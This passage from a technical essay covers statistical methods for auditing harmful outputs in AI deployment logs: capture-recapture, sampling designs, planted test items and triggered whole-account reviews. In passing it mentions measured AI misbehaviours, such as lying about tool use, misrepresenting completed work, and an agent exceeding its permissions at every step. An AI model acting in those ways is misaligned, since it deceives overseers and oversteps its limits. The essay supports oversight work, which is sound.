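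Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini replied to Link in *On identifiability in capture-recapture models*, where they showed that the distribution is identifiable within several commonly used families. Link accepts that this can hold within a family, but he objects that an analyst rarely has grounds for choosing one family over another. His two standard models come from different families.

A lower bound needs no such choice. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that one kind of maximum-likelihood estimate converges to the sharpest lower bound the data allow for the undetected share. A simpler bound uses only f₁ and f₂, the numbers of conversations caught exactly once and exactly twice. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that six reviews miss, on average, at least 15f₁²/(36f₂)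 conversations. In Link's first example this gives about 10, which is below both 15 and 22. An auditor could report that at least ten conversations went unseen per 100 caught, but could not put an upper limit on the number.

### Selection that depends on harm

Many reviews start from a signal that something may be wrong. OpenAI, for example, says it learns of illegal content through its own detection methods or through reports from users and third parties. If T outputs are harmful and each is detected with probability d, the expected number found is dT. If the number found doubles from 100 to 200, T may have risen from 1,000 to 2,000 while d stayed at 10%, or d may have risen from 10% to 20% while T stayed at 1,000.

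Knowing the size of the log doesn't help here, because the fraction of all outputs reviewed isn't the fraction of harmful outputs reviewed. Let a be the probability that a harmful output reaches review and b the probability that a harmless one does. Then

odds of harm among reviewed outputs = odds of harm in the log × a/b

Suppose the harmful share of reviewed outputs rises from 20% to 33%, which doubles the odds from 1:4 to 1:2. Harm may have become twice as common in the log, or a new classifier may be twice as good at choosing what to review. An analyst who sees only the reviewed outputs can't tell which happened.

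Published counts of child-safety reports show how much detection and reporting practices can affect the data. In the United States, online platforms send these reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), platforms' reports of child sex trafficking rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes the rise to a law that expanded what platforms must report, and considers the higher figure more realistic. It also received more than 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, but 1.1 million of these, over two thirds of the total, came from Amazon AI Services and contained no actionable information.

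OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the first half of 2026. OpenAI explains in an earlier child-safety report that several reports may concern the same user or piece of content, and that the total includes supplementary reports on serious cases. The figure is therefore not a count of harmful outputs or of accounts.

Harm-dependent selection can also hide the accounts with the most harmful outputs. For example, a log might contain 1,000 accounts whose users each received one harmful output that upset them, and ten accounts whose users each extracted 100 on purpose. If 10% of the upset users report the output and the deliberate users never report, the auditor will see about 100 accounts with one report each and will miss the ten accounts that hold half of the harmful outputs.

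A random audit can separate changes in harm from changes in detection. If it finds 100 harmful outputs and users had reported 12 of them, about 12% of harmful outputs lead to reports, give or take three percentage points. Repeating the audit a few months later shows whether that share has changed. Applying one fixed classifier to both periods is a weaker check, because the classifier may miss new kinds of harm.

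### Traffic that nobody sampled

Some outputs have no chance of entering the sample. Williams and colleagues excluded OpenAI's API, its coding agent Codex and employee traffic from their main experiments, along with the temporary chats, business customers and other groups mentioned earlier. They say their estimates are most representative of the remaining traffic.

The excluded traffic could be more or less harmful than the sampled traffic. People with something to hide may prefer temporary chats, and a coding agent can delete files, which an ordinary chat can't. But business customers may mostly ask for routine work. We can't tell from the sample which effect is larger.

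Let c be the share of outputs that the sample covers, m the rate of harm among them and u the unknown rate among the rest. The overall rate is

cm + (1 − c)u

Without further assumptions, u can be anything from 0 to 1. With 80% coverage and a measured rate of 0.1%, the overall rate is at least 0.8 × 0.1% = 0.08% and at most 0.08% + 20% = 20.08%. This range treats the measured rate as exact, so a larger sample of the covered traffic wouldn't narrow it. Assumptions about the other 20% do:

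| Assumed rate in the unsampled traffic | Lowest overall rate | Highest overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 100% | 0.08% | 20.08% |
| At most ten times the measured rate | 0.08% | 0.28% |
| Between a third of the measured rate and three times it | 0.087% | 0.14% |
| The same as the measured rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Covering more traffic helps only when coverage is nearly complete. At 99% coverage, the upper bound is still about 1.1%, eleven times the measured rate. The sample would have to cover about 99.9% of traffic to keep the bound within twice the measured rate without any assumption.

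It is often more useful to ask what rate of harmful outputs in the unsampled traffic would change a decision. If the developer would delay a release at an overall rate of 0.2%, the rate in the unsampled traffic would have to be 0.6%, six times the measured rate, to cause a delay. People who know the excluded products may be able to judge whether that is plausible, even if they can't estimate the actual rate.

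Missing data affects the count distribution differently depending on whether the sample leaves out whole accounts or only some conversations. If it leaves out 20% of accounts, the distribution among the other 80% is unaffected, and each excluded account could have any count. If it leaves out temporary chats, an account with no harmful outputs in the sample may have received some in those chats. Unless the developer knows which accounts used temporary chats, the lower bound on the number of accounts with no harmful outputs could be zero.

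The study's GPT-5.4 conversations also all came from two weeks in March 2026, so applying their misbehaviour rate to a whole year assumes that the other weeks were similar. In the earlier models' traffic, Williams and colleagues found that the typical variation in misbehaviour rates within one model's deployment was greater than the typical change from one model to the next, though updates to system prompts may explain part of that variation.

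### Calibrating with planted items

Extra data can make a partly known design usable. Kaiser (2025) makes this point about recovering a distribution from noisy measurements in *Deconvolution of distribution functions without integral transforms*. When the analyst doesn't fully know the error distribution, the target is identifiable only with additional data.

One source of such data is a set of test items with known answers. Suppose an auditor plants 500 harmful outputs in a log and the review process finds 60 of them, a detection rate of 12%. If it also finds 120 real harmful outputs, the estimated total is 120/0.12 = 1,000, with a standard error of about 15%. Most of that error comes from the planted items, so planting more would reduce it.

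The method assumes that the process is as likely to find a planted item as a real one. Developers may well plant clear cases because people agree on them, and clear cases are easier to find. If the process is twice as likely to find a planted item as a real one, the estimated total will be half the true total. Planting also can't measure how often users report harm, since no user sees the planted items unless the developer exposes people to them.

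### Two independent audit streams

The overlap between two separate methods of finding harmful outputs can show how many both have missed. If the first method finds A harmful outputs, the second finds B, and C appear in both, the estimated total is AB/C. The second method has found a fraction C/A of the outputs the first found, and the estimate assumes that it found the same fraction of the harmful outputs the first missed.

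*Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* lists four assumptions behind this estimate. The population must not change between the two samples, no identifying marks may be lost or misread, the samples must be independent, and every member must have the same chance of capture. A stored log with reliable identifiers satisfies the first two assumptions, but independence and equal chances of capture are harder to meet.

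Consider a log with 1,000 harmful outputs, 200 blatant and 800 subtle. Users report half of the blatant ones and 5% of the subtle ones, while a classifier finds 90% and 10%. The expected findings are:

| | Users report | Classifier finds | Both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 100 | 180 | 90 | 200 |
| Subtle | 40 | 80 | 4 | 800 |
| Pooled | 140 | 260 | 94 | 387 |

The pooled estimate is more than 60% too low because the same blatant outputs turn up in both streams. Estimating each group separately gives the right answer. This requires only that, among outputs with the same recorded characteristics, the chance that one stream finds an output does not depend on whether the other did. *drpop* (2021), a paper on capture–recapture software, states this independence condition formally. However, the estimate of 800 rests on an overlap of just four outputs and could easily be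 off by half.

Dependence can also make the estimate too high. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) gives the example of two lists that mainly cover people in different regions. Similarly, suppose one audit stream finds 30% of the harmful outputs in a phone app and 5% of those on a website, and the other stream does the reverse. If the app and the website each have 500 harmful outputs, each stream finds 175 and the two should share only 15, so the estimated total is about 2,040, roughly twice the true total of 1,000.

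An auditor can't use the data to test whether the two streams are independent, because that would require knowing how many outputs both missed. The auditor can, however, calculate what other assumptions would imply for the pooled findings above. The odds ratio measures dependence by comparing the odds that the classifier finds a reported output with the odds that it finds an unreported one.

| Assumed odds ratio | Missed by both | Estimated total |
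|---|---|---|
| 1 (independence) | 81 | 387 |
| 2 | 162 | 468 |
| 5 | 406 | 712 |
| 10 | 812 | 1,118 |

All four rows fit the findings perfectly. The true odds ratio in this log is about 8.5, but an auditor couldn't determine that from the pooled findings. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) argues that models with different assumptions can produce arbitrarily different totals while fitting the data equally well, so an analyst who can't justify an assumption should not publish an estimate. A table like this one is a reasonable alternative if the auditor can defend a range for the odds ratio.

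If an auditor selects outputs at random, the selection can't depend on what users reported, so one random stream is enough to make the two streams independent. The same grader should not decide what counts as harmful in both, because both would then miss any harm that grader fails to recognise.

### A range of plausible matrices

Sometimes the auditor knows the design approximately. Perhaps the sampling rate was meant to be 10%, but lost records and failed uploads could have put it anywhere from 8% to 12%. The auditor can then repeat the inversion for each plausible matrix and report the range of answers. For a sample in which 98 accounts show one harmful output and one shows two, the results are:

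| Assumed sampling rate | Accounts with one | Accounts with two | Total harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 938 | 156 | 1,250 |
| 10% | 800 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 12% | 694 | 69 | 833 |

The highest estimate of the total is 1.5 times the lowest, but the ratio is 2.25 for accounts with two harmful outputs and would be 7.6 for a top bin of five, because errors in the rate compound at higher counts.

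These figures leave out sampling noise. To include it, the auditor can calculate the strict bounds described earlier for each matrix, then take the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound. This interval keeps its 95% coverage as long as the true matrix is among those considered. An auditor who varies only the rate can easily leave out the true matrix. If the sample might consist of whole conversations instead of separate outputs, the auditor also has to include the matrix for that design.

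### Outside auditors and public conversations

Researchers outside a company usually have no production log to sample. They can substitute public conversations, but the sampling design is then unknown because they don't know how those conversations relate to real traffic. OpenAI measured the resulting error with WildChat, a public set of one million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators had offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published.

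Williams and colleagues took 100,000 WildChat conversations, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final response, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in production. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for simulations based on recent production data. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These predictions are informative, but they are weak evidence that one model is safer than another.

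Outside auditors also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which some of OpenAI's graders use. Hiding it raised the average error for categories of misalignment from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Sheahan and Carroll extended the comparison to five models and found that 95% of the WildChat predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. For six categories they considered most relevant to agentic use, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed work, errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. That ratio seems inconsistent with the 3.6-fold average error they report for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. The two averages were probably calculated differently, and a few very large errors may account for most of the 37-fold figure. WildChat's poor predictions of such behaviour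 are still unsurprising, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user turns and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

The comparison covers only average rates, so it can't show whether public conversations would reveal how harm is distributed across accounts. The result may not hold for other developers either. Sheahan and Carroll tested 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, and the ranking agreed closely with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in synthetic scenarios. But an OpenAI model was the judge, and agreement between two tests doesn't show that either predicts rates in real use. Williams and colleagues note that WildChat may suit OpenAI's models better than others because it consists of old ChatGPT conversations. They encourage other companies to compare public data with their own traffic, which an outside auditor can't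 do without the company's help.

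## Choosing an audit design that avoids the inversion

Before drawing a sample, an auditor can change the sampling design, which often helps far more than a better estimator. Thinning discards most of the information about how harmful outputs are spread over accounts, and no later calculation can recover it. Other designs keep that information with almost the same resources. Internet engineers measured the difference for packet flows and found it was very large.

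### What sequence numbers did for flow counts

The main tool was Fisher information, which measures how much one observation helps to determine an unknown quantity. It is the average squared derivative of the log-probability of an observation with respect to that quantity. If changing the unknown hardly changes the probability of any observation, the derivative is close to zero and so is the information. By the Cramér–Rao bound, no unbiased estimator based on n independent observations can have a variance below 1/(n × information per observation).

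*Fisher Information of Sampled Packets* (Ribeiro, Towsley and colleagues, 2006) illustrates the bound with flows of one or two packets, 12% of which have two. A router samples 1% of packets, and the analyst uses only flows whose first packet is in the sample. Only 1% of the two-packet flows used also have their second packet in the sample. The variance bound for the share of two-packet flows is about 12/n, compared with 0.106/n if the router recorded every flow's size, so the analyst needs over 100 times as many flows for the same precision. The paper prints the bound as 1,092/n, but its intermediate figures give 12/n.

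Their main case used traffic from an internet backbone, with flows of up to 20 packets and a sampling rate of one in 200. They calculated how many sampled flows an unbiased estimator needs to estimate the share of one-packet flows with a standard error of 0.1 (ten percentage points), which is a modest target.

| Information used | Sampled flows needed |
|---|---|
| Packet counts | More than 2.25 × 10¹⁶ |
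| Packet counts and start flags | More than 3.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Sequence numbers and start flags | 40,000 |

A start flag marks the packet that opens a flow, and the second estimator discards flows whose sample lacks one. Sequence numbers give each packet's position in the flow's data. If the router samples the first and ninth packets, the analyst knows that the flow had at least nine. An analyst using counts alone can recognise a 20-packet flow only if the router samples all 20 packets, which has a probability of one in 200²⁰. With sequence numbers and start flags, the first and last packets are enough, and the probability of sampling both is one in 40,000.

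The figures for counts alone are probably much too low. Tune and Veitch later derived an exact formula, which gives more than 10⁴⁰ flows for a distribution of this kind. The discrepancy may arise because ordinary computer arithmetic carries about 16 digits, too few to invert such a badly conditioned matrix.

Ribeiro and colleagues also showed that count-only estimates can look precise when they are wrong. Maximum likelihood estimates of the share of one-packet flows were about 0.32 in each of two traffic recordings and varied very little between repeated samples. The true shares were 0.36 and 0.09. The estimates depended heavily on the algorithm's starting guess, so their agreement across samples was not evidence that they were accurate.

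### Which log fields could help

Sequence numbers help to measure a flow because every packet counts towards its size. Deployment logs have similar fields, such as turn numbers, timestamps and conversation lengths, but few outputs are harmful, so an auditor can't use these fields to count the harmful ones. If an auditor finds harmful outputs at turns 3 and 40, they can tell from the turn numbers that there were 36 outputs in between, but not how many of those were harmful. These fields give an account's total number of outputs, which is only an upper limit on the number of harmful ones.

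The analogy works better when harm comes in unbroken runs. Suppose an agent misunderstands its permissions and exceeds them at every step until the session ends. If the auditor found harmful actions at steps 15 and 60, all 46 actions from step 15 through step 60 would then be harmful. The auditor can test the assumption by reading a few steps in between.

A running total of policy violations on each account would be the closest equivalent to a sequence number. But it would count only the violations that the developer's systems had detected, so their errors would carry over into the total.

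The account identifier is more basic, because without it the auditor can't tell whether two harmful outputs belong to the same account. It also lets separate teams merge their samples. Ribeiro and colleagues found that combining estimates from two internet monitors gave a standard error about 50% higher than combining the monitors' samples first. In the two-bin log from earlier, if two teams each sample 10% of outputs and average their naive estimates of N_2, the standard error is about 70 accounts. If they merge their samples by account before estimating, it falls to about 52, because they can then identify an account with two harmful outputs even when each team sampled only one of them.

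Other fields help the auditor decide which outputs to label. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) groups outputs by a confidence score and compares ways of dividing a fixed audit budget among the groups. One of them, Neyman allocation, gives each group a share proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. In the earlier log, with 20,000 flagged outputs and a budget of 20,000 labels, this rule assigns about 4,400 labels to flagged outputs and 15,600 to the rest, close to the split in the best row of that table. The auditor first has to estimate the standard deviations from a pilot sample.

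### Fewer accounts, read in full

Tune and Veitch compared designs that use the same number of sampled packets. Their proposal, dual sampling, samples the first packet of each flow at one rate and the rest at another. It discards flows whose first packet it missed and uses sequence numbers to fill gaps in the others. Raising the second rate while lowering the first gives fewer but more complete flows. When the second rate is 100%, the design becomes whole-flow sampling.

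They proved that the variance bound keeps falling up to that point for every flow size from two packets up, and for one-packet flows except in unusual traffic. They write that "quality wins convincingly" in the trade-off between the quality and quantity of sampled flows. Veitch and Tune (2015), in *Optimal Skampling for the Flow Size Distribution*, later described whole-flow sampling as optimal and designed a less resource-intensive method whose efficiency is within a constant factor of that optimum.

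Routers need these substitutes because sampling whole flows means looking up every passing packet in a table. A developer with a stored log can retrieve all of an account's outputs. It could also imitate dual sampling by selecting some accounts and then labelling a fraction of the outputs in each. But the log wouldn't show how many harmful outputs were missed between the labelled ones, so labelling only part of an account reintroduces thinning. The fraction should therefore be at least one half, the threshold above which the number of clean accounts is easy to estimate.

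Sample-and-hold is designed to find the largest flows. The router samples packets at a low rate and, once it has sampled one from a flow, records every later packet in that flow. Clegg, Haddadi and colleagues (2007), in *Towards Informative Statistical Flow Inversion*, tested it on half an hour of backbone traffic, recording about one packet in a hundred under each design. Packet sampling recorded packets from 207,126 flows, while sample-and-hold recorded packets from 614 flows, averaging 674 packets each. A version that starts recording only at a flow's first packet covered 68,618 flows. If an auditor reviewed all later outputs from every account that appeared in a random sample, most of the reviewed outputs would likewise come from heavy users.

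The auditor can avoid this by following an account only after finding a harmful output in it. An account with j harmful outputs then shows i of them with probability p(1 − p)ʲ⁻ⁱ, because the auditor misses the first j − i and catches the next one. The estimate for each count above zero is

N_i = (N*_i − (1 − p) · N*_{i+1}) / p

Each estimate uses only two neighbouring bins, so the noise does not grow exponentially with the count. An estimate can still be negative when the higher bin happens to contain more accounts. Clegg and colleagues note this weakness in their version.

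### One budget, six designs

Suppose a log has a million accounts with 100 outputs each. One account in 1,000 has ten harmful outputs and the rest have none, so there are 1,000 affected accounts and 10,000 harmful outputs, an average rate of 0.01%. The auditor can review a million outputs, which is 1% of the log, and the grader makes no errors.

| Design | Affected accounts found | Harmful outputs seen in each | Relative error of average rate |
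|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of all outputs | 96 | One in 91 accounts, more in about 4 | 10% |
| 10% of outputs in 100,000 accounts | 65 | One in 39 accounts, more in 26 | 13% |
| 50% of outputs in 20,000 accounts | 20 | About 5 | 23% |
| 10,000 whole accounts | 10 | All 10 | 32% |
| Sample, then read later outputs after a hit | 95 | Anything from 1 to 10 | 10% |
| Sample, then read the whole account after a hit | 95 | All 10 | 10% |

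In the first four rows, reading more of each account gives better counts but, as with any grouped sample, a less precise average rate. Tune and Veitch proved a similar exception to their rule. Whole-flow sampling is usually far better than packet sampling for each share, but it is not better for every weighted sum of the shares, because packet sampling's errors can cancel in a sum, as they did in the two-bin example.

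The auditor can still learn from 1% of all outputs that harm is concentrated. They would estimate that a typical harmful output belongs to an account with about ten, give or take five, using the average of j(j − 1) as before. But they would know almost nothing about how many accounts are affected. A log in which 5,000 accounts have one harmful output and 263 have 19 has almost the same total number of harmful outputs, but more than five times as many affected accounts. A 1% sample from it should show 92 accounts with one hit and four with more, which is indistinguishable from the first row.

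An auditor who reads 10,000 accounts in full can easily tell the two logs apart. The first log should yield about ten accounts with ten harmful outputs each, while the second should yield about 50 accounts with one harmful output each and two or three accounts with 19 each.

The last row is the triggered audit described with the sampling matrices, which combines the advantages of the other designs. The auditor samples 0.99% of outputs, finds harmful ones in about 95 accounts, and reads the other 99 outputs in each of those accounts. This follow-up takes about 9,400 reviews, less than 1% of the budget. An account with one harmful output is almost as likely to be read in full as in the whole-account audit, and an account with ten is more than nine times as likely.

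Reading only the later outputs cuts the follow-up by about half but makes the estimates much less precise. The 95 accounts would be spread almost evenly over observed counts from 1 to 10. The estimate of N_10 would have a standard error of about 320 accounts, compared with about 100 in the triggered audit. The estimates for lower counts, which should be zero, would typically be off by more than 400. This design makes sense mainly when the earlier outputs no longer exist.

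The triggered audit keeps the number of reviews low only if false hits are rare. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the auditor would open about 100 clean accounts, which adds 10,000 reviews. At 1%, the auditor would open nearly 10,000 clean accounts and almost double the total number of reviews. Carefully rechecking each hit before opening the account prevents most of these extra reviews. If the grader misses some harmful outputs, the weights also have to use the lower effective sampling rate.

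A random sample of whole accounts is still useful for finding harm that is visible only across several outputs, because no single output would trigger a reading. The auditor could use a tenth of the budget to read 1,000 random accounts. This would raise the triggered audit's error in estimating the average rate only from about 10% to 10.5%. If none of the 1,000 accounts contained such harm, the auditor could be 95% confident that it affected fewer than 0.3% of accounts.

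Existing flags can also make whole-account audits more efficient. Suppose an automatic filter marks 5,000 accounts, including 800 of the 1,000 affected ones. The auditor could read all 5,000 and use the other half of the budget to read 5,000 unmarked accounts. The auditor would find about 801 affected accounts, with an exact count for each, and the error in the average rate would fall from 32% to 20%.

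### Privacy, retention and long histories

Whole-account audits intrude on fewer people, but more deeply. Sampling 1% of outputs in this log would include outputs from about 634,000 accounts, usually one or two from each. The whole-account audit covers the complete histories of 10,000 accounts, at least 9,900 of which should be harmless. The triggered audit covers only about 95 histories, though some may belong to people in distress who have written about very private matters.

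Counting harm by account also requires the account identifiers that Williams and colleagues deleted. OpenAI says it reports only aggregate findings from that work. A count distribution is also an aggregate, so publishing it need not expose anyone. Replacing each identifier with a random code would keep an account's outputs linked without storing a name. This would protect people only partly, because they often reveal who they are in what they write.

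If a developer deletes logs after 30 days, even an auditor who reads every log can count only the harmful outputs from those 30 days. An account with one harmful output a month for ten months would appear in each of ten monthly audits as an account with one. The auditor can add up the monthly totals, but can't combine the monthly distributions into a yearly one without following accounts from month to month.

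Long histories are also hard to grade. An account with thousands of outputs may exceed what a model can process at once, and it can take as much work to grade as dozens of ordinary accounts. In 2025, Anthropic described a monitoring method that summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries. It can find harm that emerges only in aggregate, such as a click farm producing fake engagement. Summaries are less suitable for counting, because a harmful output left out of the first summary will be missing from every later one. An auditor who needs counts should label the outputs one by one and use summaries to look for patterns.

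### What cheaper graders change

Sampling is unnecessary if a grader is cheap enough to label every output. If a small model costs a hundredth as much per output as a careful review, labelling all 100 million outputs costs the same as the original million reviews. The remaining problem is that the small model makes errors.

Suppose a classifier screens about 100 million outputs, of which 10,000 are harmful. If it catches 90% of the harmful outputs and has a false positive rate of 0.01%, it will flag about 9,000 harmful outputs and 10,000 harmless ones. Carefully reviewing all 19,000 would remove the false positives. If the misses are independent, the result is equivalent to thinning that keeps each harmful output with 90% probability, and inverting it amplifies noise very little.

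The auditor would also need to check some outputs that the small model passed as harmless. A second budget of a million careful reviews would leave about 980,000 for this, and the auditor should find about ten of the 1,000 missed harmful outputs. The estimate of the number missed would have an error of about 32%, or about 3% of all harmful outputs. Doubling the budget would therefore cut the error of the average rate from 10% to about 3% and give the auditor nearly complete counts for most affected accounts.

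Human reviewers can also concentrate on the outputs where the model grader is least reliable. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example with two groups of outputs. People review 6.5% of the group where the LLM judge predicts human ratings well and 12.1% of the other, for a total of 94 human ratings. That would be too few for rare harm, because 94 randomly chosen outputs from this log would almost certainly contain no harmful ones.

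The counts will be nearly complete only if the small model's misses are also independent. The small model might instead miss all the harm in certain accounts, as in the earlier example of slang. To check, the auditor can carefully read the whole account that produced each of the ten or so missed outputs. If the misses are independent, the small model should have caught most of the other harmful outputs in those accounts.
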